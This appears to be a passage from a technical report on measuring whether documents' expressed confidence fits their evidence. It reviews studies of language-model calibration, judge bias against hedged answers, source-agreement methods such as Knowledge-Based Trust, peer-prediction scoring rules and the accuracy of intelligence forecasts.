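Every model's slope was below 1. Qwen3, an open model, had the lowest, 0.13, when it answered without reasoning first. With that slope, an update of 6 decibans should have been about 0.8, which would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.23 instead of 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had higher slopes but also overreacted. Random variation explains some of the low slopes. A model that writes out its probability may give a different number on each run, and the researchers note that this noise pushes the measured slope toward zero.

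### Low probabilities and large updates

A model can overreact to evidence, changing its probabilities too much, and still give probabilities that are too low, mostly because they were too low to begin with.

Suppose that half of all claims of some kind are true and that one favourable trial should double the odds. The probability should then rise from 0.50 to 0.67. A model that starts at 0.10 and quadruples the odds reaches only 0.31, which is far too low even though the model gave the trial twice the weight it deserved. If the trial was unfavourable and should have halved the odds, the right probability would be 0.33, but a model that started at 0.10 and quartered the odds would reach 0.03.

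If a corpus scorer's model starts with too little confidence in every claim in a field, almost every document will seem to overstate its evidence, but comparing the documents with each other would remove much of the error. Overreaction is harder to correct because it varies with the results each page mentions. The model would give too much credit to a page that describes one striking trial and too little to a page that honestly reports one failed trial.

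Igoe and colleagues also found that the models tended to give more weight to results shown early. Letting a model reason before answering reduced this effect by about half a deciban. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the weight given to a supporting and an opposing result together differed from the sum of their separate weights by 7.5 decibans, more than a factor of five in the odds. A scorer could therefore give the same set of trials a different rating if the writer had listed them in another order. Rating the evidence several times in shuffled orders and averaging the results should reduce the problem, though it takes proportionally more computation.

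Models should also respond most to the most relevant evidence. Biologists ranked the types of evidence in EDB-Bio by how directly each bears on the hypothesis. In the drug data, for example, a test of the same drug on other cells ranks above a summary of the drug's effects on all genes. Claude Opus 5 gave disproportionate weight to those summaries. Even the model that followed the biologists' ranking best had rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.37 between the relevance of a result and the size of its update. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the biologists' ranking may partly explain this. If the models do misjudge relevance, a scorer might respond more to a broad review of water filters than to a trial of the filter in question.

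### Training on outcomes

Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 on the 96,000 hypotheses with known outcomes to produce a set of models called Ibis0. Two versions write out a probability, one after reasoning and the other directly, and were trained with a reward of 1 minus the probability's Brier score. The third is a classifier that calculates a probability without writing any text.

| | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Average calibration error |
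|---|---|---|---|
| **Always 0.5** | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| **Qwen3 with reasoning** | 0.297 | 0.704 | 0.270 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.260 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.239 |
| **Ibis0, answering directly** | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.032 |
| **Ibis0 classifier** | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.066 |

The classifier had the best Brier score and AUROC, but its slope of 0.41 shows that it still overreacted to single results. The version that answers directly had a slope of 0.89, the only one statistically compatible with 1. A scorer that rates all the evidence in a document at once might therefore use a classifier, while one that adds studies as it finds them might do better with the direct version. Reasoning before answering gave no advantage after training, so a corpus scorer could skip it and use much less computing.

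The researchers work for Edison Scientific, the company that built Ibis0, so they have an interest in its success. They have released the data, the trained models and the code, so others can check the results. The comparison also favours Ibis0, because it was trained on 96,000 cases in the same format, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were given only instructions. When the researchers rescaled every model's probabilities using known outcomes, nearly all of the difference in calibration disappeared. The classifier kept a smaller lead in Brier score, 0.171 against 0.200 for Claude Opus 5.

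Some of the classifier's success has little to do with judging evidence. On the hypotheses about genetic variants, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.73 before seeing any results, and 16 results added only 0.05. On the hypotheses about which genes cancer cells need, it started near 0.5 and the results added 0.18. The larger gain is better evidence that a model can learn to weigh experiments.

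For 53% of the test hypotheses about genetic variants, the hidden result had leaked into the data used to develop the models, where it appeared as evidence for another hypothesis. Removing all overlapping cases changed Ibis0's average scores by no more than 0.006, so leakage can't explain the improvement.

Igoe and colleagues trained classifiers on two of the fields and tested them on the third to find out whether the skill carries over to new subjects. These classifiers kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration, but essentially none of the improvement in discrimination. Training on other fields taught them roughly how high their probabilities should be, but not which hypotheses in the new field were likelier to be true. Their Brier scores in the unfamiliar fields were 0.234, 0.254 and 0.299, so only one was better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 0.5.

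Even the transfer of calibration may be an artefact. Igoe and colleagues point out that half of the hypotheses in each of the three fields were supported, so a classifier that learned this rate from two fields would have the right base rate for the third. The fields in a training corpus don't share a base rate. Developers who trained a scorer on drug trial outcomes therefore shouldn't expect it to sort strong claims from weak ones in, say, tax law, and probably shouldn't trust its probabilities there either.

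Evidence in EDB-Bio is easier to judge than evidence on a web page in one respect, because each result is a structured record that includes its effect size and statistical significance. A corpus scorer would first have to extract that information from prose, and many pages leave it out.

A trained model may still help a scorer decide which sources to open. Igoe and colleagues hid all the results and used Ibis0 to estimate how much uncertainty revealing each one would remove. The first result chosen this way removed 0.155 bits of uncertainty on average, while fully settling a question with even odds would remove 1 bit. Asking a model to choose a result removed at most 0.062 bits, and choosing at random removed 0.023. A scorer able to check only two of a document's thirty citations might choose them the same way, although this requires several model calls for each candidate.

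### ClimateX and judging from memory

When a page makes a claim without presenting evidence, the scorer has to rely on what its model learned in training. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) tested how well models could do this for climate science in *CLIMATEX*. They collected 8,094 statements from the latest IPCC reports, in which expert authors had labelled each statement with a confidence level. They then removed the labels from 300 of the statements and asked three models from 2023 to rate the confidence in each as low, medium, high or very high.

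GPT-4 did best, choosing the experts' level 47.0% of the time when the prompt included four labelled examples and 44.3% without them. Three people with no expertise in climate science chose it 36.3% of the time. On Lacombe and colleagues' scale of 0 to 3, GPT-4's average answer rose by only 0.32 for each step up in the experts' confidence, even with the examples.

All three models overestimated the experts' confidence in statements labelled low or medium. Part of this is unavoidable, because a wrong answer about a "low" statement can only be too high. GPT-3.5-turbo's average over all the statements was slightly below the experts', so it must have underestimated their confidence in some of the others. The third model, Cohere's Command-XL, was overconfident overall, by about 0.7 of a level.

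The models may also have been repeating labels from their training data instead of assessing the state of the science. Their answers followed the experts' levels more closely for the report that came out before GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ended. That model's average answer rose by 0.44 per level for the earlier report and by only 0.19 for the two later ones. Lacombe and colleagues thought this strongly suggested recall, but noted that the reports cover different subjects.

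These figures are out of date because developers have long since replaced all three models. Results from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because the reports and their labels have been public for years and are probably in its training data. A fair test would need expert ratings published after the model's training data ended.

### Judges that penalise hedging

So far the models have judged evidence or short statements, but a corpus scorer also reads the writer's wording, which could influence its judgment. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether wording affects language models that grade answers (model judges). The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions and had GPT-4o add a hedge or a booster to each without changing its content. A judge was then given the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and decided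 whether that version was correct.

As a judge, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of 844 correct GPT-4 answers when they were worded plainly, but only 73.7% when they were hedged. Llama-3-8B, the smallest judge, accepted 95.0% of the plain versions and 47.8% of the hedged ones, while GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones. Boosters, which are words that express certainty, had a smaller effect than hedges but usually lowered acceptance too.

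Nine people graded a sample of 100 answers, three for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain and boosted versions and 87.0% on the hedged one. GPT-4o's accuracy, measured over all 2,000 answers, fell by about 10 percentage points when the answers were hedged. The human sample is small, but a drop that large would probably have shown up.

Some of the added hedges were extreme. About one in ten was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and others included "I don't know" and "seems unlikely". A judge might reasonably reject an answer that begins with a refusal to answer, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect of milder hedges such as "may" or "suggests". Still, the human graders saw the same kinds of hedges and disregarded them.

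The bias was strong enough to reverse a comparison between models. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the older GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of cases, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. Warning the judges about such phrases, or asking them to reason step by step, reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

It isn't clear whether judges from 2025 and 2026 share this bias. The closest later work is probably *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench to test 18 judges for twelve biases, including a preference for confident answers over hedged ones. The researchers separate bias from ordinary error by counting only cases that a judge got right before they changed an irrelevant feature of the answer. They found significant biases among current judges, but some judges were much more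 susceptible than others.

Research on a different bias, the preference for long answers, also suggests that results for one judge may not apply to another. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred padded answers, Claude preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found hardly any preference for length in judges tested in March and April 2026, but warned that other instructions might give a different result. Developers of a corpus scorer should therefore test how the judge they plan to use responds to hedges.

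### How the bias would distort a hedging score

The 2024 experiment was about whether answers were correct, so the bias against hedging may be larger or smaller when a model rates evidence. If the bias is present, its effect depends on how the scorer works. When developers ask a model for a single rating of how well a document's confidence fits its evidence, the bias directly lowers the ratings of hedged documents, and the filter will favour boldly worded ones.

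A scorer that calculates the gap c − s, the expressed confidence minus the confidence the evidence supports, has a different problem. Suppose the judge lowers its estimate of s by b(1 − c), so that heavier hedging lowers it more. The measured gap becomes

c − [s − b(1 − c)] = (c − s) + b(1 − c).

Let s be 0.6 and b be 0.5. A careful writer who expresses 0.6 should have a gap of 0 but gets 0.2, so the scorer wrongly finds overstatement. A bold writer who expresses 0.9 should have a gap of 0.3 and gets 0.35. The two writers' gaps should differ by 0.3 but differ by only 0.15. To get a gap of 0, a writer would have to express only 0.2, which is far too timid. The same bias would therefore favour bold writing in an overall rating and excessive hedging in a calculated gap.

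Zhou and colleagues reduced judges' biases by training them to ignore irrelevant features, including confident wording. This would only partly work for a corpus scorer, which should ignore wording when estimating s but needs it to measure c.

### Blinding the judge

The remedy is to divide the work. One model rates the confidence expressed in the original text. Another rewrites the claim and the evidence in neutral language, and a judge that never sees the original wording rates how well the evidence supports the claim. The program then subtracts one rating from the other.

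Suppose a page reads, "Engineers fitted the filter in twelve homes on one street, and lead fell in eleven. This clearly proves that it lowers lead in tap water." The judge would receive the claim "The filter lowers lead in tap water" and the evidence "Twelve homes on one street; lead fell in eleven." If the writer had put "This may suggest" instead of "This clearly proves", the judge would receive the same two lines, so the writer's choice of wording could not affect its judgment.

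The rewriting should keep words that look like hedges but are part of the claim or the evidence. "The filter lowers lead in some homes" is a narrower claim than "The filter lowers lead". "This medicine may cause drowsiness" usually means it makes some people drowsy, so removing "may" would turn it into a claim about everyone. If the engineers say their meters may have been faulty, the judge needs to know, because that is a reason to trust the readings less.

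Developers can check the rewriting by preparing plain, hedged and boosted versions of the same passages. After rewriting, the blinded judge should give all three the same s, apart from random variation. Showing the same judge the three versions before rewriting would reveal how large its bias was. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey that covers the use of model judges, recommends that experiments use different model families to write and judge the text, randomise the order of the variants, and check the judge against a human sample. A corpus scorer could likewise rewrite with one model family and judge with another.

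It may also help to hide who wrote the text. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to answers and found that judges preferred answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an unspecified human, and ranked those attributed to a language model last. They also preferred answers dated 2025 to answers dated 1950. A scorer could use a document's date to find the right evidence and then withhold the date from the judge. The scorer should still give the judge facts about the source that affect the strength of the evidence, such as whether the filter's manufacturer chose the twelve homes.

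Blinding also discards information when the writer knows more than she shows, like the engineer with unpublished test records. That is appropriate if s measures only the support presented on the page, but it is a loss if the scorer wants the best estimate of whether her claim is true.

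## Can the kind of claim, or agreement among sources, set the expected confidence?

A scorer that weighs evidence can do little with a page that presents none. It could instead estimate how likely the claim is from the kind of claim or from how many other sources make it. Neither method requires reading the writer's evidence, so both take fairly little work to run on a whole corpus. But because they ignore that evidence, both tend to misjudge a writer whose evidence is better than usual.

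### Six kinds of claim

No standard classification of claims seems to exist for this purpose, nor any measurement of how often each kind is true in ordinary web text. The list below is provisional, and its examples are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | Wording it usually calls for |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof** | Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. | Flat, if the proof is sound. |
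| **Settled fact** | Lead is poisonous. | Flat, because a hedge would suggest a doubt that hardly any specialist has. |
| **Causal claim from a single study** | The filter lowers lead in tap water. | "Suggests" or "may", unless the study is large and well designed. |
| **Forecast** | The city will replace its lead pipes by 2035. | A probability, or a word such as "likely". |
| **First-hand report** | My tap water tasted of metal last week. | Flat about what the writer noticed, hedged about the cause. |
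| **Value judgement** | The city should pay for the filters. | Flat or "I think", with any hedges on the facts behind it. |

Value judgements fit the scheme badly because calibration applies only to claims that are true or false, and philosophers disagree about whether value judgements are either. A scorer can leave them out and rate only the factual claims that support them, such as a claim that filters cost less than new pipes.

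Sorting sentences into these kinds is harder than it looks in the table. "My rash cleared up after I fitted the filter" reports the writer's experience, but it also hints that the filter was the cause. A claim can also change kind over time, as when a result from one study becomes a settled fact after many others confirm it. Settled and contested claims are the hardest to tell apart, because the difference depends on what competent people think. Specialists may have settled a question that people still argue about online, or may still be arguing about one that is presented as closed in popular articles.

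### A rule that expects hedging 67% of the time

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a rule based on the kind of claim. The paper introduces DISCO, a method for finding patterns in a model's behaviour while limiting the share of false discoveries. In one test task, a language model searches for topics on which another model states disputed claims as settled facts. The sample questions include "Do seed oils cause systemic inflammation?" and one about what caused the Bronze Age collapse.

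A program searches each answer for hedging words and counts the answer as unhedged if it finds none. The searching model then tests whether more than 33% of the answers on a topic are unhedged. The task's instructions justify this threshold by stipulating, without measured evidence, that a well-calibrated model should hedge on contested topics at least 67% of the time.

Gemini 3.5 Flash did the searching, and GPT-4o mini answered 600 questions per run. DISCO reported about 12 patterns per run, and nearly all held up in a separate check using 100 new questions to GPT-4o mini. About 42 of 100 answers on a topic must be unhedged for the rate to exceed 33% by a statistically significant margin.

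Madras and colleagues also tried spreading the questions evenly over a fixed list of topic categories. This produced about two reported patterns per run, and none held up. There may have been too few questions in each category, or the categories may not have matched the cases where GPT-4o mini leaves out hedges. A corpus scorer with a fixed list of claim types could have the same mismatch.

The rule was designed for a model's answers and doesn't carry over easily to documents. Its 67% rate describes many answers taken together, so we can't use it to grade a single page that states one contested claim flatly. That page could belong to the 33% that the rule allows. The test for hedges is also more likely to count longer answers as hedged. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing a listed hedge, about 60% of ten-sentence answers will count as unhedged, but only 13% of forty-sentence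 answers.

More importantly, the rule doesn't check whether the unhedged answers are wrong. A contested topic can include claims with very strong support, and a model that hedged everything except those claims would be doing well.

### An example with two base rates

Suppose a scorer's designers find that 95% of settled-fact claims and 40% of single-study causal claims are true. The scorer uses these base rates as the expected confidence, q, and penalises the squared distance between q and the confidence expressed. A writer then gets the best score by expressing 95% confidence in every settled-fact claim and 40% in every single-study causal claim, whatever her evidence for each one.

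But the second class is a mixture. Suppose a fifth of its claims come from large randomised trials and are true 90% of the time. The rest come from weak studies and are true 27.5% of the time, so 40% of the whole class is true. A writer who expresses 0.9 confidence in a claim from a large trial has matched her evidence, but the scorer gives her a distance of 0.25. Another writer who expresses 0.4 for the same claim gets a distance of 0, although his confidence is 50 percentage points too low.

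The first class can hide the opposite error. If nine-tenths of its claims are certain and the other tenth are popular beliefs, half of which are true, the overall rate is still 95%. A writer who repeats one of those beliefs with a confidence of 0.95 also gets a perfect score.

Across all the single-study claims, distance from q reverses the ranking of the writers, as it did for the engineer with private test records. Suppose one writer expresses 0.9 about claims from large trials and 0.275 about the rest, while another expresses 0.4 about everything. The first writer's true average Brier score is 0.0625 better, but her average distance from q is 0.0625 worse. These two differences are always equal if her probabilities are right, because both equal the variance of those probabilities within the class.

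### Sensitivity to topic instead of error

A writer who knows only the base rate of true claims in each field can look skilled. Suppose half of her claims are about chemistry, where 95% are true, and half are about nutrition, where 40% are true. She expresses 0.95 confidence in every chemistry claim and 0.40 in every nutrition claim. She is perfectly calibrated, and her AUROC (how well her confidence ranks true claims above false ones) is 0.81. Within either field, though, her AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing, because she gives true and false claims the same confidence.

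A scorer based on the kind of claim rewards this behaviour. The 67% rule has the same weakness, since a model could satisfy it by adding "may" to every answer about seed oils, without distinguishing the right answers from the wrong ones. A tester has to measure discrimination within each kind of claim to find out whether a writer or a scorer can detect errors.

Base rates are more useful as a starting point that evidence can change. A probability of 0.40 means odds of about 0.67. If a large trial multiplies those odds by 13.5, they rise to 9, which is a probability of 0.90. A claim with no evidence stays at 0.40. This method correctly separates the two writers in the example and gives the scorer a probability to use for a page that cites nothing.

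The designers would still have to measure the base rates. For each kind of claim, estimating a rate near 40% to within five percentage points takes about 370 claims with known outcomes, and the sample has to include claims that are hard to check. Dividing the classes more finely makes each one more uniform but brings back the reference-class problem.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

Agreement among sources can separate claims of the same kind, which base rates can't. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes what is probably the largest attempt to use it on web pages. The team, at Google, wanted to rate websites by the accuracy of their facts instead of their popularity. They define a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct, so a site isn't marked down for having only a few facts if they are right.

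The difficulty is that the system knows neither which sources are accurate nor which facts are true. It estimates both together, in these steps:

1. Sixteen extraction programs turn web text into triples of a subject, a relation and a value, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA).
2. Every source gets a starting accuracy, 0.8 by default.
3. The system estimates which values each page really states, and gives more weight to the extraction programs that seem reliable.
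4. It estimates which value is true, and gives more weight to the sources that seem accurate.
5. It resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it states, then returns to step 3 until the estimates settle.

Step 3 matters because the extraction programs make far more mistakes than the pages do. In an example from the paper, four pages give Obama's nationality as USA, two wrongly give Kenya, and two don't mention it. Five programs of varying reliability read the eight pages and produce twelve extractions of each value, so a simple count would be a tie. The better programs mostly agree with each other, so the system treats many of the Kenya results as misreadings.

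In step 4, a source with accuracy A adds a vote of

ln(nA / (1 − A))

to the value it states, where n is the number of possible wrong values. With A at 0.6 and n at 10, each vote is ln 15, or about 2.7. The four pages give USA 10.8 votes and the two others give Kenya 5.4. The probability of each value is proportional to e raised to its votes, so USA gets 0.995 and Kenya 0.004. In step 5, the fact then raises the estimated accuracy of the four pages and lowers that of the other two.

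Dong and colleagues ran the system on 2.8 billion triples from more than two billion pages, and it produced scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. But 74% of pages contributed fewer than five triples, which is too few to score a page alone, so one version of the system combines such a page with others from the same site.

They checked ten triples by hand from each of 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed mostly because their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site stating that its films are in Hindi, and none failed because its facts were false. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of popularity based on links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. These checks suggest that a high score is reliable,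 but they don't show how many accurate sites the system missed.

A second test casts doubt on using agreement among sources as a substitute for known answers. The team compared the system's probabilities with Freebase, a public database of facts. The average squared error was 0.105 when every source started at the default accuracy and 0.054 when the starting accuracies came from Freebase. Only 11.5% of the test triples were true, so giving every triple a probability of 0.115 would have produced an error of about 0.10. Agreement alone therefore did no better than a constant, though the comparison is rough because the system gave no probability for some triples. The improvement came from adding facts that people had already checked, and some of it may be circular because Freebase provided both the starting accuracies and the answers for the test.

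The method suits names, dates and places better than the claims on which writers most often misjudge their confidence. It assumes that each question has one true answer. Its triples also can't record the writer's hedges, so "she may have been born in Wales" and "she was born in Wales" could become the same triple. A page that is given its site's score can be marked down for mistakes on the site's other pages. Forums often scored low, partly because of errors such as a Yahoo Answers user's claim that Catherine Zeta-Jones is from New Zealand. A careful mechanic's post on such a forum would get the same low score.

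### Scoring forecasters against one another

Knowledge-Based Trust compares stated values. Economists and computer scientists have developed related methods for stated probabilities, which are closer to expressed confidence. The proxy scoring rules of Witkowski and colleagues can use an estimate built from the whole group's forecasts, and they rank forecasters correctly on average if that estimate is unbiased.

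The simplest estimate is the group's average. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that this might work because individual errors partly cancel, which usually makes a combined estimate better than any one member's. Forecasters then have a reason to be honest if they all trust the combined estimate more than their own belief and expect the others to be honest too. But a forecaster who thinks the group is wrong has a reason to shift their forecast toward the average, so Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee honesty in theory.

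*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) recommends an "extremized" average, which the scorer has moved away from 0.5, and cites evidence that it is close to unbiased. The scorer moves the average because each forecaster usually has only part of the evidence. Suppose five people start from even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 0.7. Their average is 0.7, but the five pieces together justify about 0.99. If all five read the same article, 0.7 was right and extremizing makes the estimate worse.

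Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, instead use a substitute for the truth with known error rates and correct for its errors. Suppose a fact-checker wrongly rejects a share m of true claims and wrongly passes a share f of false ones. Let T be the writer's Brier penalty if the claim is true and F her penalty if it is false. The corrected penalty is

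[(1 − f)T − mF] / (1 − m − f) when the checker passes the claim, and

[(1 − m)F − fT] / (1 − m − f) when the checker rejects it.

On average, the corrected penalties equal those a writer would get from the true outcomes. For example, suppose m is 0.2, f is 0.1, and two writers make only true claims, one with confidence 0.99 and the other with 0.80. Scored directly against the checker's verdicts, their penalties average 0.196 and 0.160, so the less confident writer gets the better score. The corrected penalties average 0.0001 and 0.04, which match the penalties from the true outcomes. But a single corrected penalty for the first writer is either −0.28 or 1.12, so the average is reliable only over many claims. The correction also becomes less stable as m + f approaches 1. At exactly 1, the checker's verdicts are unrelated to the truth and no correction is possible.

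Someone scoring a corpus seldom knows the error rates. Liu and Chen therefore also show how to estimate them from how people agree and disagree on many questions, using one person's answer as the substitute truth for another's. In tests on seven sets of human judgements, the resulting scores ranked people in much the same order as scores based on the true outcomes. On data from a large forecasting competition, the estimated scores were close to the true average Brier scores.

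The guarantee depends on several conditions, and web pages violate most of them:

- People's errors must be independent once the truth is fixed. Pages copy one another.
- Each person must have the same error rates on every question. A medical site that starts writing about tax law probably won't.
- The scorer assigns questions to people at random. Writers choose their own subjects.
- The scorer must know whether true or false answers are more common overall. Agreement can't reveal this, because a group that is mostly right and a group that is mostly wrong can agree in the same pattern.

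Liu and Chen report that the second condition was reasonable in several human datasets where everyone answered similar questions. They warn that earlier methods, which reward people for matching others, measure agreement rather than answer quality. In experiments with such methods, people settled into dishonest answering patterns more often than the honest one.

### Five pages that repeat one source

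The independence condition causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose five pages state that a filter removes 99% of the lead in tap water, and all five took the figure from the manufacturer's press release. An engineer who tested the filter writes on a sixth page that it removes 60%.

With the same settings as before (an accuracy of 0.6 for every page and ten possible wrong values), the 99% figure gets five votes of 2.7 and the engineer's figure gets one. The system gives the 99% figure a probability of 0.99997 and the engineer's figure 0.00002. If it counted the press release once instead of counting every copy, the two figures would tie at 0.38 each, with the remaining probability spread over values that nobody has proposed.

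The errors then affect the confidence scores. If the engineer expresses 0.9, her squared distance from q is 0.81, close to the maximum, while the five pages get almost 0 for stating the press release's figure flatly. Step 5 also lowers her page's estimated accuracy, so its votes on other questions count for less. Liu and Chen's method would fail similarly, because pages that always agree appear to make almost no errors, so the correction changes almost nothing.

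A scorer should therefore count a claim's independent sources instead of the pages that repeat it. This is easy when pages name their source. Otherwise the scorer has to infer copying, and shared mistakes are better evidence of it than shared truths. Two accurate pages will agree on a birthplace even if neither copied the other, but two pages with the same misspelt name and the same wrong year probably have a common source. Dong and colleagues left copying out of their model because in 2015 nobody had managed to scale copy detection to billions of sources.

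### Errors without copying

Sources can also make the same error without copying each other. Suppose five laboratories each test whether the filter works, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and the odds were even beforehand, five positive results give a probability of 0.999 that the filter works. If there is also a 10% chance that the standard meter has a fault that makes every filter seem to work, that probability falls to 0.80, barely more than the 0.75 that a single positive result would give.

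More agreement can even lower the probability, which falls to 0.52 after twenty positive results. Twenty laboratories that are each wrong a fifth of the time should have disagreed at least once, so their unanimity is a sign that the meter is faulty. Comparing their reports would not reveal the fault, because each laboratory did its own work and wrote its own report. A scorer could allow for common faults by limiting how far agreement can move q, but someone would have to estimate how likely one is in each field.

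### The correct dissenter

The first page to report that the meter is faulty will contradict all the others. Knowledge-Based Trust gives a dissenting source more weight if it has been accurate elsewhere, but rarely enough to outweigh the others. With the settings above, one page needs an accuracy of about 96% to match two opposing pages and 99.999% to match five.

Most pages that contradict a broad consensus are presumably wrong, so a low q for them is reasonable on average. But the few that are right would also get a low q, and they may be among the most valuable documents in the corpus. A scorer that used only agreement would remove the first correct paper on a subject along with the cranks' pages, but keep later pages that repeat its finding after the consensus has changed.

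The Bayesian Truth Serum, an older method that Liu and Chen credit with starting this line of research, can favor a minority answer. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Suppose 40% of respondents say the filter's true figure is 60%, but on average respondents predicted that only 20% would. That answer scores well although most people reject it. Ordinary documents seldom include such predictions. A dissenting writer often describes the majority view before rejecting it, which at least shows that she knows about it but doesn't distinguish her from cranks, who do the same.

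Disagreement among sources is easier to use than the majority's verdict. When competent, independent sources disagree on a question, a page that states either answer without mentioning the dispute is probably overconfident, and the scorer can mark it down without deciding who is right. The engineer should likewise acknowledge the published 99% and explain why her result differs. If she gives her measurements, the scorer should judge her confidence by the strength of that evidence and ignore how many pages disagree with her. If she gives none, the number of independent sources on each side is a better guide than her unsupported claim.

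## Can later events show which documents were rightly confident?

A claim's resolution is the event or finding that settles whether it was true. If an engineer contradicts five copies of a press release, a scorer that counts pages will deny her credit, but it can give her that credit if later tests confirm her figure, which may take years. Resolutions also help the engineer with unpublished test records, whom the scorer had ranked below an uninformed writer. If a scorer learned how 26 independent claims that both had written about turned out, it would rank her first about 97% of the time without seeing her records.

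Old documents are a natural place to start because many of their claims can now be checked. Suppose an article from 2018 reads, "The city will probably replace its lead pipes in the next few years." Someone has to decide whether "the next few years" ends in 2021 or 2023, and whether the claim counts as true if 5% of the lead pipes remain. They should decide before looking up what happened, or they may choose the reading that fits the outcome. They also have to assign a probability to the word "probably".

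### Inferring probabilities from published forecasts

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, devised a method for forecasts as vague as this one. They tried it on 14 documents about international politics: nine by the private intelligence company Stratfor, three by the publisher Jane's, and two declassified US National Intelligence Estimates. It has four steps:

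1. The researchers list the future events that a document forecasts and keep close to its wording. They leave out forecasts that depend on some other event.
2. Several readers each write down the probability that the document implies for each event, whatever they believe themselves. The researchers average the answers. If the document gives no time period, the researchers set one.
3. Other people, who have never seen the document, research whether each event happened. Their list gives no sign of whether the document expected the event. They answer on a five-point scale from true to false, with "I don't know" in the middle.
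4. The researchers compare the inferred probabilities with the outcomes, using the same measures as for numerical forecasts.

Three forecasts from the 2007 estimate on Iraq illustrate the procedure.

| Event (January 2007 to July 2009) | Readers' probabilities | Raters' verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arab groups in Kirkuk will violently resist what they see as Kurdish encroachment.** | 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | Yes, don't know | True |
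| **Outside actors will not be a major driver of violence in Iraq.** | 0.80, 0.85, no answer | No, don't know | False |
| **Turkey will eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq.** | 0.70, 0.30, 0.50 | Yes, no | Unresolved |

The estimate said only that Turkey was "determined" to eliminate the safe haven, so readers had to guess how likely a determined country was to succeed. Their guesses ranged from 0.30 to 0.70.

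The 14 documents contained 237 forecast events. The raters settled 187 of them, 115 as true and 72 as false. The three people who read every document agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement). But one reader's probabilities averaged 0.71 and another's 0.62, so a writer could look nine percentage points more confident depending on who read the document.

The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, with inferred probabilities differing from the share of events that happened by an average of 11 percentage points. They seemed to discriminate poorly between events that happened and those that didn't, with average inferred probabilities of 0.74 and 0.52. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to writers skipping the obvious and describing events they expect more often than events they don't, so that 61% of the forecasts fell between 0.7 and 0.9. Even an excellent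 forecaster would seem to discriminate badly within such a narrow range. The researchers conclude that calibration is the more informative measure for published documents, and that error scores become useful when every source answers the same questions.

The raters also made mistakes. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed only 79% of the time. If they were equally accurate and erred independently, each was right about 88% of the time, because 0.88² + 0.12² is about 0.79. Such errors pull the observed share of true claims toward half, which makes confident writers look overconfident. Of 51 events with an inferred probability of 0.9, raters judged 80% true, and correcting for their errors raised this to 84%. Over the whole set, the correction barely changed the calibration results.

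A more serious objection is that readers may write down what they believe instead of what the report implies. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, similarly had readers infer probabilities from intelligence reports. A commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that these inferred probabilities correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts. That could be because a reader who trusts a report will adopt its view. But these readers also had knowledge of their own that could have affected the probabilities they inferred, since when they moved their forecasts away from what a report implied, they tended to move in the right direction.

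### Six years of Canadian intelligence forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, used probabilities supplied by the writers themselves, so they didn't have to infer any. The writers were 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts attached a probability to each forecast, such as "very unlikely [1/10]", on a scale with nine permitted values. The finished reports kept the words but omitted the numbers.

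Many of the judgments dropped out before Mandel and Barnes could score them.

| Stage | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| **All judgments in the reports** | 3,881 |
| **Forecasts that don't depend on a condition** | 2,315 |
| **Forecasts with a numerical probability** | 1,943 |
| **Forecasts with a clear outcome** | 1,562 |
| **Forecasts used in the analysis** | 1,514 |

Two outside experts determined the outcomes. On 50 forecasts that both of them coded, they agreed 90% of the time.

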